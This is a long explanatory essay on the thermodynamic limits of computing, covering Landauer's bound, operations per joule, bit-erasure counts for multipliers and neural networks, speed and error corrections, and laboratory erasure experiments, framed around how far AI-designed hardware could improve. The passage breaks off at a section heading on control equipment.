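# The physical limits of computing, and how much faster AI-designed hardware could become

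## What is being estimated, and in which units

The laws of physics limit how little energy a computer can use and how quickly it can work. The two limits that matter most here are Landauer's limit, which is the least heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information, and Bremermann's limit, which is the most bits per second that a given mass could process. Today's hardware is far from both. The questions are how much it could improve before reaching these limits, and whether AI systems that design chips could achieve that improvement.

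Published estimates differ by a factor of thousands. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the room for improvement at about a factor of 100 with present chip technology, and at a million or more if hardware approached Landauer's limit. The smaller figure relies on work from the research group Epoch, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which estimates that silicon chips of the present type could become roughly 200 times more efficient. All these figures are about energy, not how much sooner a computer would finish a job.

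Gains this large are easier to handle in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a gain of 200 times is about 2.3 orders. Orders add when factors multiply, so a gain of 100 times followed by a gain of 1,000 times is five orders. The scale can mislead, because hardware that started six orders below a limit and has gained three may look halfway there, though it still performs at a thousandth of the limit.

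### Bits, gates and operations

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between 0 and 1. A logic gate is a device that turns input bits into output bits by a fixed rule. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that these two gates and a third that copies a bit are enough to perform any computation on bits.

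A chip's gates are made of transistors, tiny switches that a voltage turns on and off. An AND gate takes about six transistors. Almost all current chips use a silicon transistor technology called CMOS. A clock, a regular electrical pulse, keeps the gates in step. Its frequency is the number of ticks per second, and one gigahertz is a billion ticks per second.

Numerical precision is the number of bits that a chip uses to store one number. Four bits can distinguish 16 values and sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers of a stated precision. (The similar-looking FLOPS, or FLOP/s, is a rate, the number of such operations per second.)

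A figure for operations per second needs to include the precision of the numbers, because multiplying shorter numbers takes far fewer transistors. Ho and colleagues counted 368 transistors in a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. If the number of gates grows with the square of the number of bits, as they assume for the simplest design, a 16-bit multiplier needs about sixteen times as many. A manufacturer can report a large jump in operations per second by moving to shorter numbers, without improving the transistors. This helps with training neural networks, which engineers can do at 8 bits and sometimes at 4, but not with running a climate model that needs 64-bit numbers.

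NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator (a chip for the arithmetic of AI models), shows how these quantities fit together. It has 80 billion transistors, a clock of 1.83 gigahertz and a peak rate of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Dividing the rate by the clock gives about 540,000 operations per tick, so most of the chip's speed comes from doing many operations at once rather than from doing each one quickly.

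A joule is a unit of energy, roughly what it takes to lift an apple by a metre. A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) gives a power rating of 700 watts for the H200, a successor to the H100 with the same peak rate. At that peak, the H200 would perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations for every 700 joules, or about 1.4 trillion per joule. "FLOPS per watt" on a specification sheet is the same quantity, because the seconds cancel.

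Thermal energy is the natural unit for such numbers. Atoms and electrons at any temperature above absolute zero move at random, and the typical energy of that motion is kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. A signal with much less energy than that is lost in the noise. One 16-bit operation on the H200 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules, or about 170 million times kT. Landauer's limit applies to erasing a single bit, and one arithmetic operation involves many bits, so this ratio is not the distance to that limit.

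### Why heat limits most chips

Nearly all the electrical energy that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Each time a transistor switches, the circuit charges or discharges a small capacitance, and the energy lost grows with the square of the voltage. A faster clock means more switching per second, so switching power scales as V²f, the voltage squared times the clock frequency. Faster clocks usually need higher voltage as well. If the voltage had to rise in proportion to the clock frequency, running a chip 20% faster would increase its switching power by 73%.

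For decades, engineers could lower the voltage as they shrank transistors, which kept power per unit of area about constant. This pattern is known as Dennard scaling. By the mid-2000s, according to the technology site TechSpot, further voltage cuts had become impractical. One reason is that a transistor that switches at a very low voltage also leaks current when it should be off. Transistors kept getting denser, but clock frequencies have risen little since then. Designers instead use the extra transistors for parallel work, and may have to leave part of a chip idle at any given moment to keep it from overheating.

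Better cooling raises the ceiling somewhat. Parker (2026), in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, describes NVIDIA's Rubin generation, in which liquid cools every component, entering at 45 °C and leaving at about 55 °C. The trade site Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA has raised the power of one Rubin chip by 500 watts to 2,300 watts, partly to allow higher clocks. If the coolant warms by ten degrees, each chip needs about three and a half litres of it a minute to carry off that much heat.

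Efficiency can also be estimated for a whole site, which has a fixed supply of power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026) reports a company projection that a 100-megawatt site could hold 40,000 Rubin chips and perform up to 2 × 10^21 4-bit operations per second. Dividing by 100 million watts gives up to 2 × 10^13 operations per joule. According to the article, the performance figure is an estimate, and real workloads are expected to reach much less. The site's figure per joule is fourteen times the H200 figure above, but this ratio doesn't measure progress in chips, because the two figures use different precisions and one covers a whole site while the other covers a single chip.

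Memory access, rather than heat, can limit a chip's speed. When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Ma and colleagues measured the power draw of a 700-watt H200 under these conditions at between 147 and 292 watts. Raising the clock above 1,590 megahertz increased power by about 9% but barely increased output.

### Five meanings of "faster"

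A claim that hardware could become a thousand times faster may refer to any of five quantities.

- **Operations per joule** is energy efficiency. With a fixed power supply, it determines how much computing a site can do in total.
- **Operations per second for one chip** is the usual headline figure for a new product.
- **Operations per second per kilogram** is the quantity that Bremermann's limit bounds. It matters to physicists and hardly at all to anyone buying computers.
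- **Time per dependent step** is how long a machine takes over one step when the next step needs its result.
- **Operations per dollar** is what a buyer with a fixed budget cares about.

Adding hardware does little to speed up steps that depend on one another. A weather simulation cannot compute noon before it has computed 11:59. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A second machine can serve a second user, but it does not by itself shorten the first user's chain of steps. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* compare the choice facing operators to that between a bus and a race car, because handling many requests together lowers the cost of each token but makes every user wait longer. The distinction between total output and the speed of each step also applies at the physical limit. Lloyd shows that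 spreading a fixed amount of energy over more gates leaves the total rate of operations unchanged but makes each gate run more slowly.

An invented example shows how differently the five measures can change. One chip performs 100 trillion operations per second at 100 watts, takes one nanosecond per dependent step, weighs a kilogram with its cooler and costs $10,000. A second, identical chip runs at half the clock speed, which we assume allows its voltage to fall to 80% of the first chip's. By the V²f rule, its power is 0.8² × 0.5 = 0.32 of the first chip's, or 32 watts. Two of these slower chips match the fast one in total output.

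| Quantity | One fast chip | Two slow chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations per second | 100 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Total power | 100 W | 64 W |
| Operations per joule | 1.0 trillion | 1.56 trillion |
| Operations per second for one chip | 100 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Operations per second per kilogram | 100 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Time per dependent step | 1 nanosecond | 2 nanoseconds |
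| Operations per second per dollar of purchase price | 10 billion | 5 billion |

The slow pair does 56% more work per joule but is twice as bad on everything else that differs. It takes two seconds instead of one to run a chain of a billion dependent steps. Over five years of constant use, it saves about $158 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, but the extra chip costs $10,000. An operator who is short of power and has money to spend would still choose slow chips, because 6,400 watts can run either 64 fast chips or 200 slow ones, and the 200 slow ones do 56% more work.

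Data-centre operators already make this trade. NVIDIA reports in *Maximizing AI Factory Performance per Watt with NVIDIA DSX MaxLPS* that cutting the power reserved for each Rubin rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts makes room for 35% more racks on the same power supply. These are NVIDIA's figures for its own product, and part of the gain comes from using power that was previously reserved but never used.

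Slowing down saves energy only up to a point, because the V²f rule covers only switching power. Memory and leakage also draw power for as long as a job runs, so they use more energy when the job takes longer. Ma and colleagues found that a fivefold cut in clock frequency lowered total power only about 1.5-fold. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, with a single request running, lowering the power cap from 400 to 300 watts per chip cut output 3.1-fold and raised the energy per token 2.5-fold. With four requests arriving every second, however, the 300-watt cap gave the lowest energy per token.

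Newer chips do not always use less energy either. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) compared the energy language models used on NVIDIA's B200 and the older H100 at equal response times. The B200 used less in 63 of 72 cases, with a median saving of 35%, but one large model used a third less energy on eight H100s than on two B200s.

### The main unit, and the order of the steps

Operations per joule is the best single unit for this question because physics bounds it directly and large sites run short of power. Davidson and colleagues also chose it because they estimate how much energy civilisation could capture, and multiplying that energy by operations per joule gives the total number of operations.

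This measure has two weaknesses. First, it counts peak operations rather than useful results. In NVIDIA's *Connecting Energy Use to Scientific Output with Science per Joule* (2026), 72 chips of the company's GB200 system did only 9 to 17% more simulation per joule than 72 older H100s on four simulations of moving atoms. Second, some arguments switch between this measure and other units. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) measures the distance to the physical limits in operations per joule, but its evidence that chip research can speed itself up is a historical trend in operations per dollar. Cheaper manufacturing increases operations per dollar without changing operations per joule, so the trend cannot simply be extended to the energy limit.

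The estimate starts with the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Multiplying that by the number of bits an operation erases gives the minimum energy for one operation. Allowing for speed, errors and control equipment then raises this minimum. The maximum rate at which matter can compute sets a separate upper limit. Comparing measurements of current hardware with the two limits gives two gaps, expressed in orders of magnitude.

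The next step is to estimate how much of the energy gap each technology could close. Conventional silicon has a lower limit on energy efficiency than physics allows. Computing without erasing bits might raise the physical limit, and atom-scale machines, an idea that goes back to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, might come closer to it. How much faster the remaining energy savings make computing depends on cooling, power supply and the share of the work made up of steps that must wait for earlier ones. Dividing the remaining orders of magnitude by the rate of progress in AI chip design so far gives an estimate in years.

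Errors in early assumptions carry through to the final estimate. Davidson and colleagues assumed about ten erased bits per 8-bit operation and found a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude between current chips and Landauer's limit. With a hundred erased bits per operation, the same calculation gives 5.5.

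## Calculate the minimum energy of an operation

The minimum energy for erasing a bit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. The number of bits an operation erases depends on the machine's design, and two reasonable counts for the same multiplication differ by a factor of about thirty.

### Erasing one bit

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the physicist Rolf Landauer pictured a bit as a particle in one of two wells separated by a barrier. The particle represents 0 in the left well and 1 in the right well. Erasing the bit means putting the particle into one chosen well, wherever it started. Landauer chose the 1 well, but the argument is the same for 0.

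If an operator knew where the particle was, the reset could take no net energy. A particle in the 0 well could be left there, and one in the 1 well could be pushed over the barrier, with a braking force recovering the energy on the way down. But a computer normally applies the same procedure to every bit, whatever its value, and Landauer showed that no single procedure can work without friction. The laws of mechanics also hold when time runs backwards, so a frictionless reset could be run in reverse. It would start with a particle at rest in the 0 well and end with it in either well, which is impossible because one starting state can lead to only one outcome. Friction makes the reset possible by turning the particle's excess energy into heat.

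The amount of heat comes from the system's entropy, k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant and W is the number of microscopic states the system could be in.

1. Before the reset, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each well corresponds to w microscopic states, the particle could be in any of 2w.
2. After the reset, the particle is certainly in the 0 well, which leaves w states.
3. The entropy of the bit has fallen by k ln 2w − k ln w = k ln 2, or about 0.69k.
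4. The total entropy of a closed system cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
5. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Therefore Q is at least kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, kT is 4.14 × 10^-21 joules, and multiplying by 0.693 gives 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. The minimum is 17% higher for a chip running at 350 kelvin, which hardly matters in an order-of-magnitude calculation. Landauer noted that his argument does not guarantee that any device can reach the minimum, though physicists have since tested the minimum on single bits in the laboratory.

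The bound falls if the bit is partly predictable. A bit that equals 1 with probability p has entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0.47 bits for a bit that equals 1 a tenth of the time. Erasing the biased bit could take less than half as much energy, but, as Landauer pointed out, only if engineers tailor the reset to those odds.

An operation can release heat without wasting energy. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bit made of one particle in a cylinder, where the top half means 1 and the bottom half means 0. A piston erases the bit by squeezing the particle into the bottom half. If the piston moves slowly enough, letting the particle push it back returns all the work. Ordinary computing rarely allows this recovery. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*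 (Bennett, 2003) explains that the bits inside a running program are determined by its input rather than random. Erasing them raises the entropy of the surroundings without lowering the entropy of the data, so the work cannot be recovered.

### Only erasure has a necessary cost

Early estimates assigned a minimum energy to many operations besides erasure. John von Neumann said in a 1949 lecture that a computer must dissipate kT ln 2 for every elementary decision and every transmission of a unit of information. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, traces this belief to a confusion between a reversible transfer of entropy from one place to another and an irreversible increase in total entropy.

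Adding a number x to a blank register y copies x, and subtracting x from y clears the copy. Each step exactly undoes the other, so neither destroys information or has a minimum energy. Overwriting y when its old value exists nowhere else does have a minimum energy, because it destroys information.

A computer can do even a long calculation without erasing its intermediate results. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, proved that a general-purpose computer can record each step, copy its answer, and then run backwards to clear the record, leaving only the input and the answer. This takes about twice as many steps and needs extra memory during the calculation.

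The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected that a machine could erase a bit without dissipating energy by using two routines, one for each value, and choosing between them according to the bit. Each routine is reversible on its own. Bennett replied that both routines must end by returning to the same next instruction. Two different histories then lead to the same state, which is an erasure even though the program has no explicit erase instruction. He accepted more of their other criticism, that Landauer's principle only restates the second law. That criticism doesn't affect the calculation of the minimum energy.

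### Why cooling does not help

The minimum energy is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings, even if the computer itself is kept colder. At 4 kelvin, erasing a bit need release only 3.8 × 10^-23 joules, 75 times less than at 300 kelvin. But a refrigerator has to pump that heat out into a room at 300 kelvin, and even an ideal one needs 74 joules of work for every joule it removes, which brings the total back to 2.87 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference*, proves the same for any pair of temperatures, and real refrigerators need more work than ideal ones. Cooling may still have other practical benefits, such as lower leakage. In deep space, where the surroundings are at 2.7 kelvin, a joule could erase about 110 times as many bits as on Earth.

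### From one bit to one multiplication

The minimum heat for a larger step depends on the possible states before and after it. Condon and colleagues give the simplest case, in which n equally likely states lead to m equally likely states and the minimum heat is kT ln(n/m). When the states are not equally likely, the fall in entropy replaces ln(n/m).

For example, an AND gate that discards its inputs starts with two random bits, which have an entropy of 2 bits. The output is 1 in one case out of four, so its entropy is H(0.25), or 0.81 bits. The gate loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules. Landauer worked through a three-bit machine that loses exactly this much, but he printed the minimum as 1.18 kT, which is the loss in bits, slightly misrounded. The correct minimum is 0.82 kT, because each lost bit releases at least 0.69 kT of heat.

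The same method gives a first estimate for an 8-bit multiplication. The machine takes in two 8-bit numbers, outputs one 8-bit number and discards the inputs, so it loses about 8 bits. Davidson and colleagues added a little for intermediate steps and rounded to reach their figure of ten bits. At ten bits, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-20 joules per operation, or about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

A second estimate comes from counting the gates inside the multiplier. The simplest design works like long multiplication on paper. It uses 64 AND gates to multiply every bit of one number by every bit of the other, then adds up the rows with 48 full adders (five gates each) and 8 half adders (two gates each), for a total of 320 gates. The same design for 4-bit numbers needs 64 gates, or about 384 transistors at six per gate, which is close to the 368 that Ho and colleagues counted. If each gate erases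 one bit per operation, an 8-bit multiplication needs at least 9.2 × 10^-19 joules, so one joule is enough for at most 1.1 × 10^18 multiplications.

| What is counted | Bits erased | Minimum energy (joules) | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and output of the whole operation | 10 | 2.9 × 10^-20 | 3.5 × 10^19 |
| Every gate in the multiplier | 320 | 9.2 × 10^-19 | 1.1 × 10^18 |

AI chips mostly use 8-bit floating-point numbers, which need a smaller multiplier. But they add each product to a running total stored at higher precision, and a simple 32-bit adder has about 160 gates. The gate count therefore stays in the hundreds.

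### When each count is right

The gate count is higher because a gate responds only to its own wires. Suppose two distant chips hold copies of the same random bit, and one has to clear its copy. No information is lost overall, since the other copy survives, but the first chip must still release kT ln 2 of heat because it cannot access the other copy to subtract its value. Condon and colleagues use a version of this example to explain why circuits release more heat than the functions they compute require. *Thermodynamics of computing with circuits* (2018), an earlier paper by Wolpert and Kolchinsky, calculated the minimum extra heat that such wiring limits cause.

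*Minimal Thermodynamic Cost of Computing with Circuits* (Yadav, Yousef and Wolpert, 2025) calculates this cost for a circuit that runs repeatedly on fresh inputs. When a run begins, each gate still holds its output from the previous run, which is correlated with the old outputs of other gates. Updating the gate destroys this correlation, and the gate cannot use it first. If all the gates have the same physical characteristics, the minimum cost is at most a fixed amount per gate plus a fixed amount per input bit. The amount per gate is one bit if the gates are most efficient when their outputs are 0 and 1 equally often.

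One bit per gate is therefore the most heat that the wiring can make unavoidable, and the minimum for a given circuit can be lower. Condon and colleagues give an extreme example, a circuit that checks whether n random bits are all 1. If it combines the bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs, the heat beyond what the function itself requires grows in proportion to n. If it works through the bits one at a time, the extra heat stays below a fixed limit however large n is, because after a few bits the running answer is almost certainly 0, and clearing a predictable bit releases little heat. This reduction assumes that engineers can tailor each gate to the statistics of its inputs and run it extremely slowly.

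Tailoring helps a multiplier less, because its wires are harder to predict. On random inputs, each of its 64 AND gates outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so each output carries 0.81 bits instead of 1. This reduces the 320 bits by only about 12.

Faster circuit designs can also have a higher minimum heat output. Yadav and colleagues compared an adder that passes carries from column to column, as people do on paper, with one that uses extra gates to work out the carries in advance. The second adder finishes much sooner, but its minimum heat output is consistently higher for long numbers.

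Forecasts about improved versions of current chips should use the figure of 320, because the gates in those chips overwrite their old outputs on every operation. The figure of 10 suits questions about what physics allows if designers can change everything inside the operation. To reach it, a multiplier would have to clear its internal results by running backwards, as in Bennett's 1973 scheme. Davidson and colleagues offer their figure as a rough limit for irreversible computing, but a multiplier made of ordinary gates could not reach it. If current chips perform 10^13 operations per joule, the figure Davidson and colleagues use, the gate count leaves room for about 5.0 orders of magnitude of improvement rather than 6.5.

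A more common mistake is to compare the energy of a whole FLOP with the minimum for a single bit. In the same example, this would give a gap of 7.5 orders of magnitude, which is one too many by the first count and two and a half too many by the second. Loose statements encourage this mistake. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) write in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* that modern computers use "a billion times more energy" than the bound, directly after giving the bound for one bit. Such a ratio is only useful if the operation, its precision and the number of bits erased are also stated.

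### Which steps of a neural network must release heat

Even 10 bits per operation overestimates the minimum loss if the machine can treat a larger piece of work as one step. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes two billion operations. At 8 bits per number, 16 million bits go in and 8 million come out, so the machine loses about 8 million bits, or 0.004 bits per operation. It uses each input in a thousand multiplications, and nothing in physics requires it to discard the input after each one.

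Tkachenko applies this reasoning to a whole neural network. Each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then applies an activation function. His model uses the common ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weighted sums are linear, and he argues that a suitable physical medium, such as an optical or electronic one, could in principle compute them reversibly, so they have no minimum energy. Choosing whether a neuron is active or inactive does have one, because the choice sets a bit, and changing that bit for the next input erases the old value.

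His bound for one run of a network with N neurons is 2kT ln 2 × f × N, where f is the average fraction of neurons that switch from active to inactive between one run and the next. He includes the factor of 2 because he assumes about as many neurons switch on as off. Networks that use only some of their neurons for each input, as many large language models do, have a lower f and so a lower bound.

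A hypothetical network of 100 layers, each with 10,000 neurons, shows how much the bound differs from the counts for single operations. It has a million neurons and about 10 billion weights, and one run takes about 20 billion operations.

- At 320 erasures per operation, the minimum is 1.8 × 10^-8 joules.
- At 10 erasures per operation, it is 5.7 × 10^-10 joules.
- By Tkachenko's formula, with a tenth of the neurons switching off, it is 5.7 × 10^-16 joules, a million times less than at 10 erasures.

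The last figure leaves out some erasures that digital hardware would have to make. When ReLU replaces a negative sum with zero, both the sum's size and its sign are lost, so a machine that had stored it in 8 bits would have to erase all 8. Tkachenko counts only the change between active and inactive. His bound also depends on a medium that computes each layer's sums in one physical process, and he does not estimate the energy needed to keep that medium's signals accurate. A digital chip that multiplies the numbers one pair at a time, with gates that overwrite their outputs, still needs a minimum of hundreds of erasures per operation.

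## Correct the minimum for speed, errors and control equipment

The minimum of kT ln 2 per erased bit holds only for a machine that works infinitely slowly. It also leaves out the energy needed to stop thermal noise from flipping bits and the energy used by the equipment that does the erasing. For ordinary logic, these corrections together raise the minimum for an 8-bit multiplication about a hundredfold.

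### Speed

Dragging an object through a fluid takes more energy the faster it moves. Suppose a bit is a particle in water that can sit on the left or the right, and erasing it means pulling the particle a distance d in a time τ. The drag force is proportional to the speed, d/τ. The energy lost is force times distance, so it is proportional to d²/τ, and halving the time doubles the loss.

Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, worked out the least energy for erasing such a bit in a fixed time, assuming that the operator can shape the forces on the particle in any way at every moment. Let t₀ be the variance of the particle's position divided by its diffusion coefficient, which is roughly the time it needs to wander across the memory. The minimum energy W then lies between two values:

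kT (ln 2 + t₀/2τ) ≤ W ≤ kT (ln 2 + 2t₀/τ)

Very fast erasures can approach the lower value because they only have to push the particle just past the middle. This halves the distance, which cuts the friction loss to a quarter. Slow erasures of a bit with a high barrier come close to the upper value.

In one of the experiments described below, the wells were 5 micrometres apart and the particle's diffusion coefficient was 1.7 square micrometres per second, which makes t₀ about 3.7 seconds. An erasure lasting a minute then needs at most 0.12 kT on top of the 0.69 kT limit. An erasure in one second needs an extra 1.8 to 7.4 kT, and one in a millisecond needs at least 1,800 kT extra. Real procedures use more energy because experimenters cannot shape the forces perfectly. Proesmans and colleagues found that the excess in five earlier experiments and calculations was about three to six times larger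 than necessary.

Smaller devices are much faster at the same energy. If the particle were 2 nanometres wide instead of 200, and the wells were 10 nanometres apart, t₀ would fall to about 150 nanoseconds. A one-nanosecond erasure would still need at least 74 kT.

Reducing friction is the other way to go faster, but fast erasure still takes extra work, now because the memory heats up. Dago and Bellon (2021), in *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes*, compare merging the two wells of a low-friction memory to squeezing a one-particle gas into half its space with a piston. The work is kT ln 2 if the piston moves slowly enough for the heat to escape. If it moves too quickly for that, the gas gets hotter and the rest of the compression takes more work.

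This extra work is limited. Dago, Ciliberto and Bellon (2023) found in *Adiabatic computing for optimal thermodynamic efficiency of information processing* that the memory's temperature can at most double, which raises the work of compression from 0.69 kT to kT. Friction adds a little more. By their formula, moving the wells once in a millisecond lost about 0.05 kT in their low-friction device, compared with 0.39 kT in one with eight times the damping.

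The drawback of low friction is that the memory cools slowly after each erasure. With the lowest friction used in that comparison, an erasure lasts about 2 milliseconds and the memory then takes about 20 milliseconds to settle. Starting the next erasure sooner would take more work because the memory would still be hot. Even so, the large speed penalty in water comes from friction, and a designer may be able to avoid most of that penalty.

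### Errors

Thermal noise occasionally gives a particle enough energy to cross the barrier between its wells. The probability on any one attempt is roughly exp(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier, so an error rate of p requires a barrier of kT ln(1/p). For one error in 10^15 attempts, this is 34.5 kT, or 1.4 × 10^-19 joules. Each further tenfold reduction in the error rate adds 2.3 kT.

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives figures that fit this rule. A glass bead in a laser trap crossed a barrier of 2.2 kT about once every 10 seconds, and one of 8 kT about once every 3,000 seconds. The formula predicts that the higher barrier should lengthen the wait 330-fold, and the observed factor was about 300.

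One error in 10^15 may not be rare enough. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors had one chance to fail per clock cycle, this rate would produce about 150,000 errors a second. Limiting the whole chip to one error a day would take about 58 kT per transistor. An AI model can probably tolerate some wrong bits in its arithmetic, but not in the instructions that run the program. The usual choice of 35 kT is a convention, but a different error rate would not change the result much because the energy needed depends only on the rate's logarithm.

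The barrier protects a stored bit. Making the erasure itself more accurate takes very little extra energy in principle. *Optimal finite-time bit erasure under full control* (Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer, 2020) gives the minimum energy, in the slow limit, for an erasure that fails with probability ε as kT [ln 2 + ε ln ε + (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)]. Allowing one failure in ten lowers the minimum from 0.69 to 0.37 kT. Going from one failure in a thousand to one in 10^15 raises it by about 1%.

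A high barrier doesn't have to release much heat either. The particle sits at the bottom of a well while the barrier rises beside it, so raising the barrier does little work on the particle, and lowering it returns that work. With the trap strengths that Bérut and colleagues report, slowly lowering the barrier absorbs about 0.8 kT of heat from the water, and raising it returns the same amount. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports an experiment in which a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT lost only 0.01 kT. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a similar test in which experimenters moved charge slowly across a resistor without erasing information and lost much less than kT ln 2.

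Ordinary logic does lose this energy because of how it charges its wires. A wire in a CMOS chip represents 1 when it is charged and 0 when it is not. To write a 1, a transistor connects the wire to a supply at a fixed voltage. Charge rushes in through the transistor's resistance, which turns as much energy into heat as the wire stores. To write a 0, another transistor connects the wire to ground, and the stored energy also becomes heat. Each change of value therefore turns the signal's full energy into heat, and that energy must be large enough to keep errors rare.

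For a wire charged this way, 35 kT is too low. Thermal noise makes the voltage fluctuate with a variance of kT/C, where C is the wire's capacitance. If the next gate reads anything above half the supply voltage as 1, an error rate of 10^-15 requires half the supply voltage to be 7.9 standard deviations of the noise. The stored energy, half of CV², is then about 126 kT. But a wire that keeps its old value loses almost no energy, so a gate that changes its output half the time loses an average of about 63 kT.

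### What the experiments measured

Bérut and colleagues first reported their test in 2012. They switched a laser beam rapidly between two points about a micrometre apart, creating two wells that could hold a glass bead two micrometres wide. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells over one second, moved the surrounding water so that it pushed the bead towards the 0 well, and raised the barrier again. They varied the length of the push, τ, and repeated each version a few hundred times. The average heat fell as τ increased, following kT (ln 2 + 8.15/τ) with τ in seconds.

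About 5% of their erasures failed, so they averaged only over runs in which the bead ended in the intended well. In their slowest series, where the push lasted 40 seconds, one erasure in five failed and the average heat over all runs was 0.26 kT. That is below kT ln 2, the minimum for a fully reliable erasure, but above 0.19 kT, the minimum for one that fails a fifth of the time. A single run can also fall below the minimum when a random kick helps, since the minimum applies to the average.

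Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, prevented failed erasures with a 13 kT barrier. Their wells existed only in software. Every 10 milliseconds a camera located a fluorescent particle in water, a computer calculated the force that a pair of wells would exert at that point, and electrodes applied it. The work of erasure, extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. In a control run, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the wells, so the particle ended up in either one at random. No information was lost, and the work was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Moving the barrier alone therefore took almost no work, which ties the 0.71 kT to the erasure.

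Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, used bits closer to those in real storage. They reset tiny magnets, each storing a bit in its direction of magnetisation, as on a hard disk, and tracked the magnetisation to find the energy lost. Neri and López-Suárez (2016), in *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, came close to the limit with a micromechanical device and related the heat it produced to the probability of error.

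The fastest of these tests used a vibrating cantilever about a thousand times quicker than the beads. Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, came within 1% of the limit in a tenth of a second. In the 2023 experiment, researchers removed most of the air around the cantilever and added brief kicks at the start and end of each movement to stop it from swinging. Even when the wells moved almost as fast as the cantilever's thermal motion, an erasure used at most twice as much energy as the limit.

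In 2025, TU Wien reported a test with ultracold atoms that extends the principle to systems of many quantum particles but has little bearing on computer hardware. The Japanese telecoms company NTT ran a more relevant test on memory cells. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in DRAM cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) studied the circuit that makes up most computers' working memory, a capacitor that stores charge behind a single transistor. Their silicon cell was small enough for a sensor to count individual electrons. The cell stored a 1 if the capacitor held at least one extra electron, and a 0 otherwise. They erased it 2,000 times near room temperature, slowly enough that going slower would not have reduced the heat.

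The cell used more energy than Landauer's limit at every setting, and the gap grew as errors became rarer. The paper's formulas, which match the measurements, give about 4.3 kT per erasure when one in 700 fails. Extending them to one failure in 10^15 gives about 30 kT, more than 40 times the limit, even if the erasure has unlimited time.

The cause is that a capacitor has one energy well rather than two, so the charge representing a 0 or a 1 sits partway up one side. When the erasure begins, the charge runs down to the bottom and its energy turns into heat, however slowly the operator carries out the later steps. NTT (2026), announcing the paper's publication in *Physical Review Letters*, concludes that approaching the limit will require memories that hold bits in a thermally stable state. A smaller capacitor also helps. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues, in *Energy Efficiency Limits of DRAM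 Cells*, find that the cell approaches the limit once the energy needed to add one electron is well above kT. The group expects the same constraint in most circuits made of transistors and capacitors, although it has tested only this one.

| Experiment | Memory | Time for the erasure | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bérut and colleagues | Bead in a laser trap | 5 s push | 2.3 kT (from the fit) |
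| Jun and colleagues | Particle in a feedback trap | 7.5 s | 3.5 kT (from the fit) |
| Jun and colleagues | Particle in a feedback trap | Extrapolated to infinity | 0.71 kT |
| Hong and colleagues | Nanomagnet | Slow | Within two standard deviations of 0.69 kT |
| Dago and colleagues, 2021 | Cantilever | 100 ms | 0.69 kT, to within 1% |
| Dago and Bellon | Cantilever | Two steps of 5 ms | 1.2 kT (from the fit) |
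| Dago and colleagues, 2023 | Cantilever, little air | Two steps of about 1 ms | At most 1.4 kT |
| Shimizu and colleagues | DRAM cell | Effectively unlimited | 4.3 kT with 0.14% errors (from the formulas) |

The fastest erasure in the table took about two milliseconds, which is several million clock cycles on a modern chip. None of these experiments erased a bit near the limit at the speed of a processor.

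### The cost of control equipment

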